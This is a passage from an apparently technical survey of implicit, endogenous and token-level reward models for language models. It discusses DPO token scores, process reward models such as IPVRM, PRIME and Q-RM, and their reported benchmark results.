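where the sum inside the logarithm runs over all possible next tokens. This expression is α times the log-probability of the observed token. Ordinary next-token training maximises the same thing, so the logits of a trained model already solve the problem. The reward they imply is

r̂(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

and its total over a complete response y to a prompt x is α log π(y | x) + V(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so the endogenous reward ranks them by how likely the model is to write them. If the responses have equal length, which Li and colleagues assume by padding them, this is the same ranking as an implicit reward whose reference model types random tokens.

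On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses and guessing would be right 50% of the time, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models trained on preferences reached 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model for a judgement reached 64.6%. The endogenous reward's accuracy varied widely by domain. It scored 91% on safety and 85% on chat, but only 57% on mathematics and 53% on code.

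The reward also changes with instructions. Li and colleagues gave the model system prompts for four domains, such as academic or literary writing, and the matching prompt gave the highest accuracy in each domain, from 63% to 77%. With the literary prompt, accuracy on academic comparisons was 32%.

These are good results for a method that needs no training, but they don't show that next-token prediction produces a general-purpose reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model that its developers had already trained on preferences, so its probabilities include some of the preference information that the method is supposed to replace.

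The scores in the experiments also differ from the totals in the theory because Li and colleagues gave earlier tokens more weight. In some experiments, the first 60 tokens carried 95% of the weight. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the arbitrary level of the logits affects the score. The experiments show that this weighted score is useful, but the theory doesn't explain why.

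Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a less favourable result for plain next-token training. Their version of inverse soft Q-learning adds a second term to the usual loss:

λ × (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))² − log π(a | s)

The expression in brackets is the implied reward. The added term penalises large rewards on the training text, so training favours one value function over another. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary next-token training.

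They then tested whether a response's total reward correlated with its quality on summarisation, translation and mathematics. For models trained the ordinary way, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. With the extra term, they were 0.41 to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. The models with the extra term were also trained on some of their own output, which helped them learn to distinguish it from the human examples. The researchers found this important for consistent correlations.

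RM-Bench compares responses to the same prompt, whereas Wulfmeier and colleagues correlated scores over whole validation sets. The total includes V(x), which next-token training leaves arbitrary, so the correlation across prompts can be weak even when the ranking within each prompt is useful.

### When the likeliest text wins

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train a model on its own endogenous reward. A model trained by imitation can accumulate errors, because one unusual token can lead to a prefix that the training data didn't cover. Their bound on the reward lost to these errors grows with the square of the response's length, while the bound after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward grows in proportion to the length. These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't guarantee that reinforcement learning improves a particular model.

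The proof assumes that the writers of the training text followed an optimal policy for the true reward, with some randomness. Under this assumption, the more common of two responses is always better. If a false claim appears ten times as often as its correction, the endogenous reward is higher for the false claim by α × ln 10. The assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen demonstrations and much less so for web text. Wulfmeier and colleagues call pretraining data "less optimal" than fine-tuning data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for familiar falsehoods.

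Even if the assumption holds, the training has an odd target. If reinforcement learning kept the entropy bonus from the derivation, the original model would already be optimal and nothing would change. Without the bonus, the optimal policy always writes the single most likely response. A penalty of strength τ for leaving the original model gives something in between, because the optimal policy then raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/τ and rescales them. With α = 1 and a penalty of 0.01, the value in Li and colleagues' experiment, the power is 101. A response that was 10% more likely than another would become about 15,000 times as likely. (This is the optimum for the unweighted reward, and real training stops well short of it.)

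Reinforcement learning on a model's endogenous reward makes its likely text more likely, which can help when the model can solve a problem but often strays from the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8% after this training. In Li and colleagues' example, the original model started writing Python code and made up the program's output, while the trained model gave a clear solution. They argue that a second round of the same training can't help because the new policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it.

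In open-ended writing, the most likely text is often bland. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that training on log-probabilities pushed a model towards predictable, formulaic prose, an effect they call triviality bias. They explain that, for a single token, the average log-probability is weighted by the new policy's own probabilities, so it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the token that was most likely to begin with.

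Their correction uses a second model. Let π_b be a general model and π_s the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. Each token's reward becomes

log π_s + k × (1 − π_s)^λ × log(π_s / π_b)

where k and λ are constants that the developer chooses. The first term is the uncorrected reward. The last factor is an implicit token score, with the general model as the reference. It is zero for a phrase that both models find equally likely, so a token gains only if fine-tuning made it more common. The middle factor reduces the correction for tokens that the fine-tuned model already considers nearly certain.

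Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing samples, then trained it further with each of the two rewards and used other language models to judge the results. Training with the uncorrected reward did better than fine-tuning alone on eight of nine writing measures. Training with the corrected reward did better than with the uncorrected one on all nine, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. Triviality bias therefore reduced the benefit of the training in these experiments but didn't eliminate it.

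In reasoning tasks, endogenous rewards can favor an argument that resembles many correct ones but contains an error. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mimetic bias and argues that these rewards measure statistical likelihood rather than logical soundness. Its method samples several solutions, discards those that fail a check at the end, and rewards steps that agree with the remaining ones. The check adds information about correctness that the model's probabilities alone don't provide.

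## Do the token scores of trained models behave as the theory says?

The token scores of any trained model are soft advantages for the reward implied by its own probabilities. Whether they also identify the words that annotators liked or disliked depends on training and must be tested by experiment.

### The first evidence

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then coloured each token of some test summaries by its score. In the correct summary of a post about a job interview, the applicant names a salary range of 38k to 45k and gets an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to 250k and the position to management. The tokens for the false salary and job level stood out in the colouring, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed.

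The training data contained only judgements of whole summaries, so the model had divided the credit sensibly among tokens without any token labels. The second error stood out even though the first had already spoiled the summary. If annotators cared only whether a summary was free of errors, the second error would have made no difference, like the choice between a and b after B in the earlier example. The result fits a reward that falls with each false statement. But an offer of 250k is also improbable straight after a range of 38k to 45k, so the same tokens would stand out if DPO had merely made the model less likely to write improbable words. Rafailov and colleagues describe the example as qualitative and call for a larger study.

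Their second test used the trained model for search. Suppose a search looks K tokens ahead for the continuation with the best combination of reward, probability under the reference model and soft value at the end. Substituting the formula for the token score gives

Σ [r + beta × log π_ref] + V(s_K) = V(s₀) + beta × Σ log π∗

V(s₀) is the same for every candidate, so the best continuation is the one the optimal policy is most likely to generate. Beam search that ranks partial texts by probability alone should therefore improve a well-trained DPO model's summaries.

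On 256 test posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the human-preferred summaries in the dataset. Using beam search to keep five partial summaries instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 is known to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The initial gain only weakly supports the theory, because beam search can also help models without preference training, and the test varied only beta and the number of beams.

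The theory does explain why the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO training while the gap between them widens. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble the reference model's own text. Token scores on such text average below zero after DPO training, so the preferred responses' implicit rewards have to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. This result confirms the algebra, which holds for any two language models, but doesn't show that the scores reflect human preferences.

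Yuan and colleagues tested their implicit process reward models on mathematics. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these solutions, each labeled right or wrong. The trained model then chose among solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Three language models wrote these test solutions, and their accuracy without selection ranged from 9.6% to 63.2%.

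The implicit model beat Yuan and colleagues' own version of Math-Shepherd while using less than 1/38 as much training data. Training it further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it. Adding more solutions per problem helped more than adding more problems.

Judging a solution by its worst step depends on how the model divides credit among the steps, so this test is harder than one that uses only the total score. But a model can pass by recognising solutions with wrong answers, without locating the mistakes. Leaving out the reference model made little or no difference if the scorer started from a model that already had preference training. Without the reference model, the score is a log-probability, so the good results don't depend on the log-ratio in the theory.

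### Training on every prefix

Training on finished solutions constrains the scores of unfinished ones only weakly. To address this, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* introduces the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), which keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix. Write v(t) for the prefix score after t tokens, divided by t. For a solution of T tokens, the loss is

−(1/T) × Σ [l × log σ(v(t) − m) + (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(v(t) + m))]

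where l is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The margin m pushes the scores of right and wrong solutions further apart.

Every prefix therefore gets the label of the final answer, as in the token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. If m were 0 and the solutions were an unfiltered sample, σ(v(t)) would also estimate the chance of success. But in the experiments m was 5 and each problem contributed one right and one wrong solution, so the researchers say their score isn't a strictly calibrated probability.

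They trained this and other reward models on solutions from four small language models, then tested them on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. The test solutions have a different format from the training solutions, whose steps carry labels such as ASSESS and VERIFY. The table gives average F1 scores. Q-RM is an explicit reward model that scores tokens.

| Base model | DPO | Implicit process reward model | IPVRM | Q-RM |
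|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

IPVRM had the highest average on all four, but it was still far below the 73.5 that the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model reached with step labels.

The differences were much smaller when the reward models chose among 4, 16 or 64 finished solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy was 28.1% for IPVRM, 26.3% for DPO and 25.1% for the implicit process reward model. With Qwen3-8B, the three averages were within 0.1 percentage points of one another. How well a model chooses among finished solutions is therefore a poor test of whether its scores within each solution are right.

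Better scores for unfinished text are a plausible cause of the improvement on ProcessBench, but IPVRM also differs from its rivals by using a margin, dividing by length, and setting beta to 10 instead of 0.05. Without the margin, F1 on Qwen3-0.6B was still 37.0, so the margin accounts for little of the gain. The reported experiments don't separate the effects of the other two changes.

Two further results fit the theory. First, F1 was higher when the researchers scored a step by its own tokens than when they used the running total up to that step (39.1 versus 32.1 for IPVRM on Qwen3-0.6B). One would expect this if the token scores act as advantages, because a running total still contains the credit from earlier steps. Second, giving more weight to early prefixes in training improved error-finding, while giving more weight to late ones improved the choice of finished solutions. The score of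 an early prefix has to show that a solution is going wrong, whereas the score of a late prefix can reflect almost the whole solution.

### Does the token score match what happens next?

IPVRM's token scores aren't simply changes in its estimate of success. The training target is the average v(t), but the token score is the change in the total, t × v(t). A little algebra gives

token score = v(t − 1) + t × [v(t) − v(t − 1)]

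The score therefore depends on both how well the solution was going and how much the token changed that. If v, the estimate of success, is 1 after 100 tokens and falls to 0.995 after the next, that token's score is still 1 − 0.505 = +0.495. The researchers point out that the token score is not a difference between two probabilities.

They also compared token scores with outcomes. They cut off solutions to the 500 MATH problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each, and let the Qwen3-0.6B model finish the solution once from each of the 2,500 branches. The correlation between a token's score and whether the branch succeeded was 0.02. The prefix value did better, with an AUC of 0.64. (AUC is the chance that a successful branch ranks above a failed one, so 0.5 would be a coin flip.)

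This result is little evidence against the token scores, because even perfect advantages would have done badly. A single continuation either succeeds or fails, and most tokens barely change the odds. If a typical token moved the chance of success by 2 percentage points and a third of the branches succeeded, the true advantages would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with the outcomes. With 2,500 branches, the sampling error is about 0.02, so the experiment can't distinguish good token scores from useless ones. Measuring a 2-point change with a standard error of 1 point would take about 4,500 continuations from each of the two prefixes.

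The same researchers also tested the scores in reinforcement learning. Their baseline was GRPO, a standard method that compares several solutions to the same problem and rewards those with the right answer. They added each reward model's token scores to this signal and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 28.7% |
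| GRPO with answer checker only | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| GRPO plus DPO scores | 14.0% | 34.3% |
| GRPO plus IPVRM scores | 16.3% | 36.3% |
| DistRL with IPVRM scores | 16.7% | 37.7% |

On the smaller model, using DPO's token scores gave slightly worse results than using none, and using the implicit process reward model's scores gave an even worse result, 13.3%. IPVRM's scores improved the results of both Qwen models, but on the two Llama models they added at most 0.5 points to the result with the checker alone.

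The last row adds distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL). Ordinary training adjusts only the tokens that the model wrote, while DistRL also adjusts alternatives that had a probability of at least 10%. One pass through the language model gives the scores of all these tokens, so DistRL doesn't need to generate more solutions.

The results don't clearly support the paper's claim that this extra step needs reliable scores. On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL added 0.1 points with DPO scores, 0.4 with IPVRM scores and 1.4 with scores from the implicit process reward model, which was the weakest of the three on ProcessBench. Alternatives were also scarce, with an average of only 1.33 tokens per position above the 10% threshold.

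The choice of reference model mattered more. For the candidate tokens, DistRL measures the log-ratio against the model that generated the current batch of solutions. Using the original model instead lowered accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B from 16.7% to 15.2%. This fits the theory, in which the token score depends on how the reference model would finish the text. After some training, the original model no longer resembles the model generating the solutions.

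The reward model must also be updated as the policy changes. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, updating the reward model on new solutions without correction drove its accuracy towards chance, because easy problems yield almost only right answers. Two corrections fixed this. One gives more weight to the rarer outcome, and the other adds the constant for each problem that the log-ratio lacks, here the log-odds of the policy's success rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two corrections raised final accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

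### Which tokens score highly, and for how long?

If token scores reflect what annotators cared about, the same tokens should remain important once the model has learned the preferences. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples and tracked the token scores in 200 responses over 15 checkpoints. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores. The top fifth early in training and the top fifth at the end shared only 56% of their tokens, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

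The ranking became more like the final one as training went on. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that some known oddities, such as large scores for punctuation and line breaks, belong to the early stage of training. They may be right, but the last checkpoint's ranking matches the final one by definition, and a ranking can become stable with the wrong tokens at the top. They measured how stable the scores were, not whether the high-scoring tokens mattered to annotators.

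They also found that scores fluctuate most where the reference model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The rank correlation between this uncertainty and the variance of the score over the second half of training was 0.86. This follows partly from the formula, because the limit of beta × ln(1/p) on the scores of correct solutions also applies to single tokens, where p is the token's probability under the reference model. This limit is about 0.01 × beta for a token with a probability of 99% and 4.6 × beta for one with 1%. A large score at an uncertain position, such as the first word of a new sentence, is therefore weaker evidence than an equally large score at a position with little uncertainty.

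### Same meaning, different words

More basically, a response and its paraphrase should get similar scores. Yong Lin and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit reward models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They trained both kinds from the same language model, on the same preferences and with the same loss, changing only how the score was computed.

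To illustrate their explanation, suppose the training data prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the last layer of the network. A language model computes the logit of each word by multiplying its internal state at the prompt by a separate vector for that word. The difference between the implicit rewards of "Yes" and "No" depends only on the vectors for those two words, so training does not change the other vectors. "Sure" and "Nope" therefore keep equal scores however long training lasts, and the model ranks them no better than chance.

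An explicit reward model multiplies its internal state after reading the whole answer by a single vector, which it uses for all answers. One training step changes the score of any answer by

learning rate × g × h(answer) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the internal state and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. If the internal state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises too.

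For longer responses, training can even change the implicit reward in the wrong direction. "Yes" and "Sure" are alternatives at the same position, so making one more likely can make the other less likely. Razin and colleagues show that the effect of a training step depends on whether the two responses share tokens and on how similar the model's internal states are for each. If the tokens differ but would fit equally well in each other's place, raising the score of a preferred response can lower the score of its paraphrase.

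The test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each prompt had four responses that express agreement, labeled as preferred in the training data, and four that express disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

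The result was less extreme with ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either chat preferences or mathematics, and measured how often each reward model ranked the better response higher.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
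| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases and the French and Spanish translations. Implicit rewards did worse when only the wording changed, but better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for this advantage to future work.

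Razin and colleagues prove that a language model doesn't have to learn to solve problems in order to judge solutions with its implicit reward. This counters a rival explanation, that it might have to because raising the reward of right answers also makes the model more likely to write them. For the model to score every right answer higher than every wrong one by a margin of δ, the total probability of right answers need not grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/beta). With δ = 1 and beta = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model's chance of writing a right answer is one in a trillion, the trained model's chance can stay below one in 45 million.

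Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. Trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one. However, the implicit model generated no valid routes itself. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that their implicit models' skill at choosing solutions didn't carry over to solving problems.

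Razin and colleagues ruled out two other differences as causes of the gap. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close it, and neither did training the explicit model on the internal states at every token instead of only the last. Their mathematical results assume that the internal states stay fixed, and the proof that implicit models do no better than chance also assumes one-token responses. But the same weakness appeared in experiments that trained all the parameters and used longer responses.

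A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Its prompts call for different styles, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a chatty explanation for teenagers, and each comes with four responses, only one of which fits. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family, built on Llama 3.1 8B, picked the right response 39.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the implicit reward of a DPO model from the same family and 25% for random guessing. In pairwise comparisons, the explicit model scored 62.7% and the implicit reward 55.4%.

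Zhou and Li tested existing models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the responses differ mainly in style. This may put the log-ratio at a particular disadvantage, because a reference model that already follows instructions gives more probability to the response in the requested style, and the log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Zhou and Li also tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which uses no reference model. It reached 61.3% on pairs, but the underlying model is different, so the comparison is loose.

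### Formula, training target or data?

The log-ratio formula causes much of the trouble with paraphrases. Razin and colleagues held the data, loss and starting model fixed, and their analysis predicted which kind of change would cause errors. More preference pairs might reduce the problem by covering more wordings, but an explicit reward model needs fewer of them because its internal states are already similar for similar meanings.

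The training target seems to matter more than the log-ratio formula for finding errors within a response. IPVRM also uses the log-ratio, yet it found errors at least as well as the explicit Q-RM on all four base models, so the formula doesn't prevent useful step scores. The low F1 scores more likely come from training only on finished solutions, although the changes to beta and length mean the whole gain can't be attributed to the target.

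Limited data and small models make both problems worse. IPVRM's lead over the implicit process reward model on ProcessBench was 13.7 points with Qwen3-0.6B but only 3.4 with Qwen3-8B, probably because a larger model estimates the scores of unlabelled prefixes better. Yuan and colleagues also found that extra solutions per problem help more than extra problems, which is consistent with this, since several solutions to one problem show where right and wrong attempts diverge. But even with Qwen3-8B, DPO's F1 was only 42.4, so its token scores don't reliably show where a particular solution went wrong.

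## Do these scores help a model learn which tokens mattered?

Token scores that can't reliably locate an error in one response may still help in training, where some of their mistakes average out over many responses. The benefit depends on how the training update uses the scores.

### The update rule under each reading

Policy-gradient training moves the language model's parameters in the direction

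Σ w_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The sum runs over the tokens or steps of a response. The gradient term is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the choice a_t, and w_t is the weight of that choice. If the only reward is a final reward R, every choice gets the weight R. If each step has its own reward, the weight of a choice is usually the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.

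Suppose a developer replaces the final reward with the exact advantages of some policy μ. From step t onwards, the intermediate values cancel and the advantages add up to

R − V_μ(s_t)

V_μ(s_t) depends only on the prefix, so the average update and the optimum stay the same for any policy μ. If V_μ predicts the return well, the updates are less noisy, so training can be faster.

The failed attempt at 17 × 24 shows a drawback of adding up the scores. The table compares three possible weights for each step:

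| What the model writes | Its own advantage | Advantages added up to the end | Q-values added up to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "We need 17 times 24." | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Step 2: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68." | +0.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Step 3: "340 + 68 = 398." | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer: "398" | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Adding up the advantages penalises the useful second step, just as the ordinary estimate (return minus value) does. The step keeps its credit only if it is weighted by its own advantage alone. This weighting gives the same average update as R, with less noise, if μ is the model in training, but it changes the average update if μ is another model.

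A Q-value also works as the weight for its own step, and the change in Q from one step to the next works as a reward. But adding up the Q-values themselves as rewards gives a positive weight to the step with the faulty sum.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, uses Q-values without adding them up. A small Llama model plays a text game with household tasks, and a second model learns the Q-value of each turn. At each turn, the next policy maximises the average Q-value minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. An advantage is a Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the situation. That amount doesn't change which policy is optimal, so Q-values and advantages should train the same policy. In the experiment, a scorer that predicted Q-values and one that only learned to rank actions in the same situation did about equally well.

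Correctness scores do not cancel in this way. Pan and colleagues write the objective for step rewards as the expected sum of the step scores, and this sum generally has a different optimum from the final reward. Suppose one approach to a problem starts with a wrong guess, corrects it in the second step, and gets the right answer 90% of the time. Another takes two correct steps but gets the right answer only 60% of the time. The first approach has the higher average final reward. But if each correct step earns an extra 0.5, the first averages 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. A developer who cares about sound reasoning may want this, but it changes the training goal rather than just helping the model reach the original one faster.

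### Whose advantage should count?

A model's own advantages add nothing to the average update, because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates them. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress under a separate policy, the prover. With π as the model in training and μ as the prover, the weight of a step is

Q_π(s, a) + α × A_μ(s, a)

where α sets the prover's influence. If the prover were the model itself, this would equal (1 + α) × A_π plus an amount that depends only on the prefix, which is the ordinary update with a larger step size.

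The researchers estimate A_μ by computing soft labels from the prover's continuations and training a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict the change from one step to the next.

The formula includes only the current step's A_μ. If it also added the prover's later advantages, the sum would be R − V_μ(s_t), and the prover would no longer affect the average update. Leaving them out preserves the prover's influence but removes the guarantee that the optimum stays the same, so the update can favour a step that the prover could exploit but the model in training could not.

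A_μ is also close to zero if the prover is so strong that it succeeds after almost any step, even a useless one, or so weak that it fails after almost any step. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let it make K attempts and keep the best. If a checker picks out correct answers perfectly, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q_π)^K, the same formula as for hard labels. For a step that raises the model's own chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, the prover's advantage is 0.28 with K = 4 but less than 0.001 with K = 32.

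Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more among the steps the model might take, and falls when they conflict with the model's own advantages. A prover can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the model it helps train.

The experiments tested the method on mathematics with Google's Gemma 2 models. Beam search using Q_π combined with A_μ was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model. For the smallest model, a prover with K = 4 worked better than one with K = 2 or K = 32. Reinforcement learning with the combined weight was over 7% more accurate than with the outcome reward alone, and it reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter models was the 2-billion-parameter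 model before reinforcement learning.

These gains are large, but the prover's checked continuations also supply information about outcomes that training on the final reward alone doesn't have. The sixfold figure counts reinforcement learning iterations and leaves out the computation needed to produce those continuations. The same caveat applies to Choudhury's version of the method. With 10,000 game attempts and no prover, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. When the target was half Q_π and half the advantage of a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time, the rate rose steadily to 82%, but the reference policy's advantages came from 70,000 attempts by that policy.

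*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compares Setlur and colleagues' combined score with ordinary continuation labels by training process reward models on the same solutions with each. The combined score raised results on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, from 38.8 to 49.6, and accuracy in choosing solutions to MATH problems from 45.4% to 47.2%, but it required generating 2.4 times as many tokens. The paper also proposes its own labels, which measure how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. A model trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, and producing them took 2% of the tokens that continuation labels needed.

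### DPO's token scores as shaping

Reinforced token optimization (RTO) takes its token scores from a DPO model. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, interpret these scores as token-level rewards. They feed them into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that trains a second network to estimate the value of each prefix. Each token's reward is

beta₁ × log (π_dpo / π_ref) − beta₂ × log (π / π_ref)

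The first term is the DPO model's token score, and the second is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last token also receives an ordinary reward model's score for the whole response.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and varied when the rewards arrived. The benchmarks use a language model as judge, and the win rates below are corrected for length or style.

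| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward for the whole response only | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, token scores paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, everything paid at the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The last row is the most informative because subtracting the DPO total leaves every complete response with exactly the reward model's score, apart from the usual penalty, so the token scores affect only the timing of the reward. This is potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential until the response ends. This version did about as well as full RTO, whereas giving the DPO total at the end did much worse. The ablation supports Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the DPO scores help mainly as shaping.

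Shaping with any potential preserves the optimum, so this use is safe even if the token scores are wrong. It also explains how the scores can help without saying anything new about which responses are best. With the whole reward on the last token, PPO's value network has to learn from scratch which prefixes lead to it, while the DPO scores provide an estimate immediately. RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off, which suggests that ordinary PPO stopped well short of its optimum. (The PPO baseline used a larger reward model than RTO, so that comparison is less well controlled than the ones among RTO's variants.)

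Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. In their example, with two possible tokens and three positions, the learner needs at most four tries instead of eight. But the proof assumes that the rewards are the exact log-probabilities of an ideal model, which means the credit assignment problem has already been solved.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that very fine-grained credit can amplify the noise in preference labels, since people judge claims and sentences rather than tokens. Its method replaces each sentence with alternatives to see how the reward model's score changes, divides the score among the sentences accordingly, and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In RTO's ablation, giving scores after each token worked better than giving them after each sentence, but the comparison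 changed only when the scores were given and didn't test a different way of dividing credit among sentences.

### PRIME and its moving scorer

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, uses the implicit process reward model of Yuan and colleagues to score tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the update. For each problem the model writes several solutions, and a token's weight combines two parts:

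- the sum of the token scores from that token to the end, compared with the scores of the other solutions
- the final reward, compared with the average final reward of the other solutions

The scorer then trains on the same solutions and their outcome labels, so it keeps up with the changing policy.

The sum in the first part equals the scorer's total for the solution minus its score for the prefix before the token. In PRIME, the prefix score therefore acts as a prediction of the total, much like an ordinary value network's output. A useful step in a failed solution can still get a negative weight as a result. Unlike in exact shaping, the scorer's total also influences which solutions the model learns to prefer, so errors in that total can change the objective. Updating the scorer on new outcomes limits this risk.

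Reinforcement learning with PRIME raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. That gain includes any improvement that training on the final reward alone would have produced, so it doesn't measure how much the token scores contributed. The final model beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with 10% of that version's training data. In the GRPO experiments described earlier, using an implicit process reward model's scores lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy.

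PRIME also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains its scorer on pairs of attempts with DPO's loss. It uses the policy from the previous round as the reference model.

### Separating the scorer from the writer

A DPO model's token scores come from the same probabilities that it uses to write. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that this causes errors, because a model can be confident and wrong. In their example, DPO gave line breaks high scores and overlooked the important numbers. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) has a separate output, Z(s, a), for each token. It trains on preference pairs by maximising

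log σ(beta × [average Z of the chosen response − average Z of the rejected one] − γ)

where γ is a constant.

The researchers say that Z gives the same advantages as the optimal Q-function. They start from a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Z). If that policy is optimal and beta is 1, Z and Q differ only by an amount that depends on the prefix. But the full loss also contains a normalising term, the log of the sum of exp(Z) over all possible tokens. The researchers drop most of this term by assuming that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic, and treat the rest as part of γ.

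This simplification weakens the claim because it removes the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. In DPO, that requirement determines how credit is divided among tokens. Without it, moving credit from one token to another in the same response leaves the average Z, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss alone can't make Z a Q-function, so the division of credit depends on how the network generalises.

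The update uses Z as a Q-value. In PPO, each token's weight is its standardised Z minus both a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a learned estimate of the average Z at that prefix. REINFORCE, a simpler method, uses the standardised Z alone. Neither method adds up the scores of later tokens, so if Z were an immediate reward, training would ignore each token's effect on later rewards.

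Compared with an outcome reward model, Q-RM raised the average share of mathematics problems solved at the first attempt by 5.85 percentage points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. On GSM8K, training converged 12 times faster. The outcome reward model was sometimes better at telling good responses from bad ones, yet the policies trained with Q-RM still did better. This is good evidence that token-level scores can help even when they are less accurate for whole responses, but it doesn't show that the scores are Q-values.

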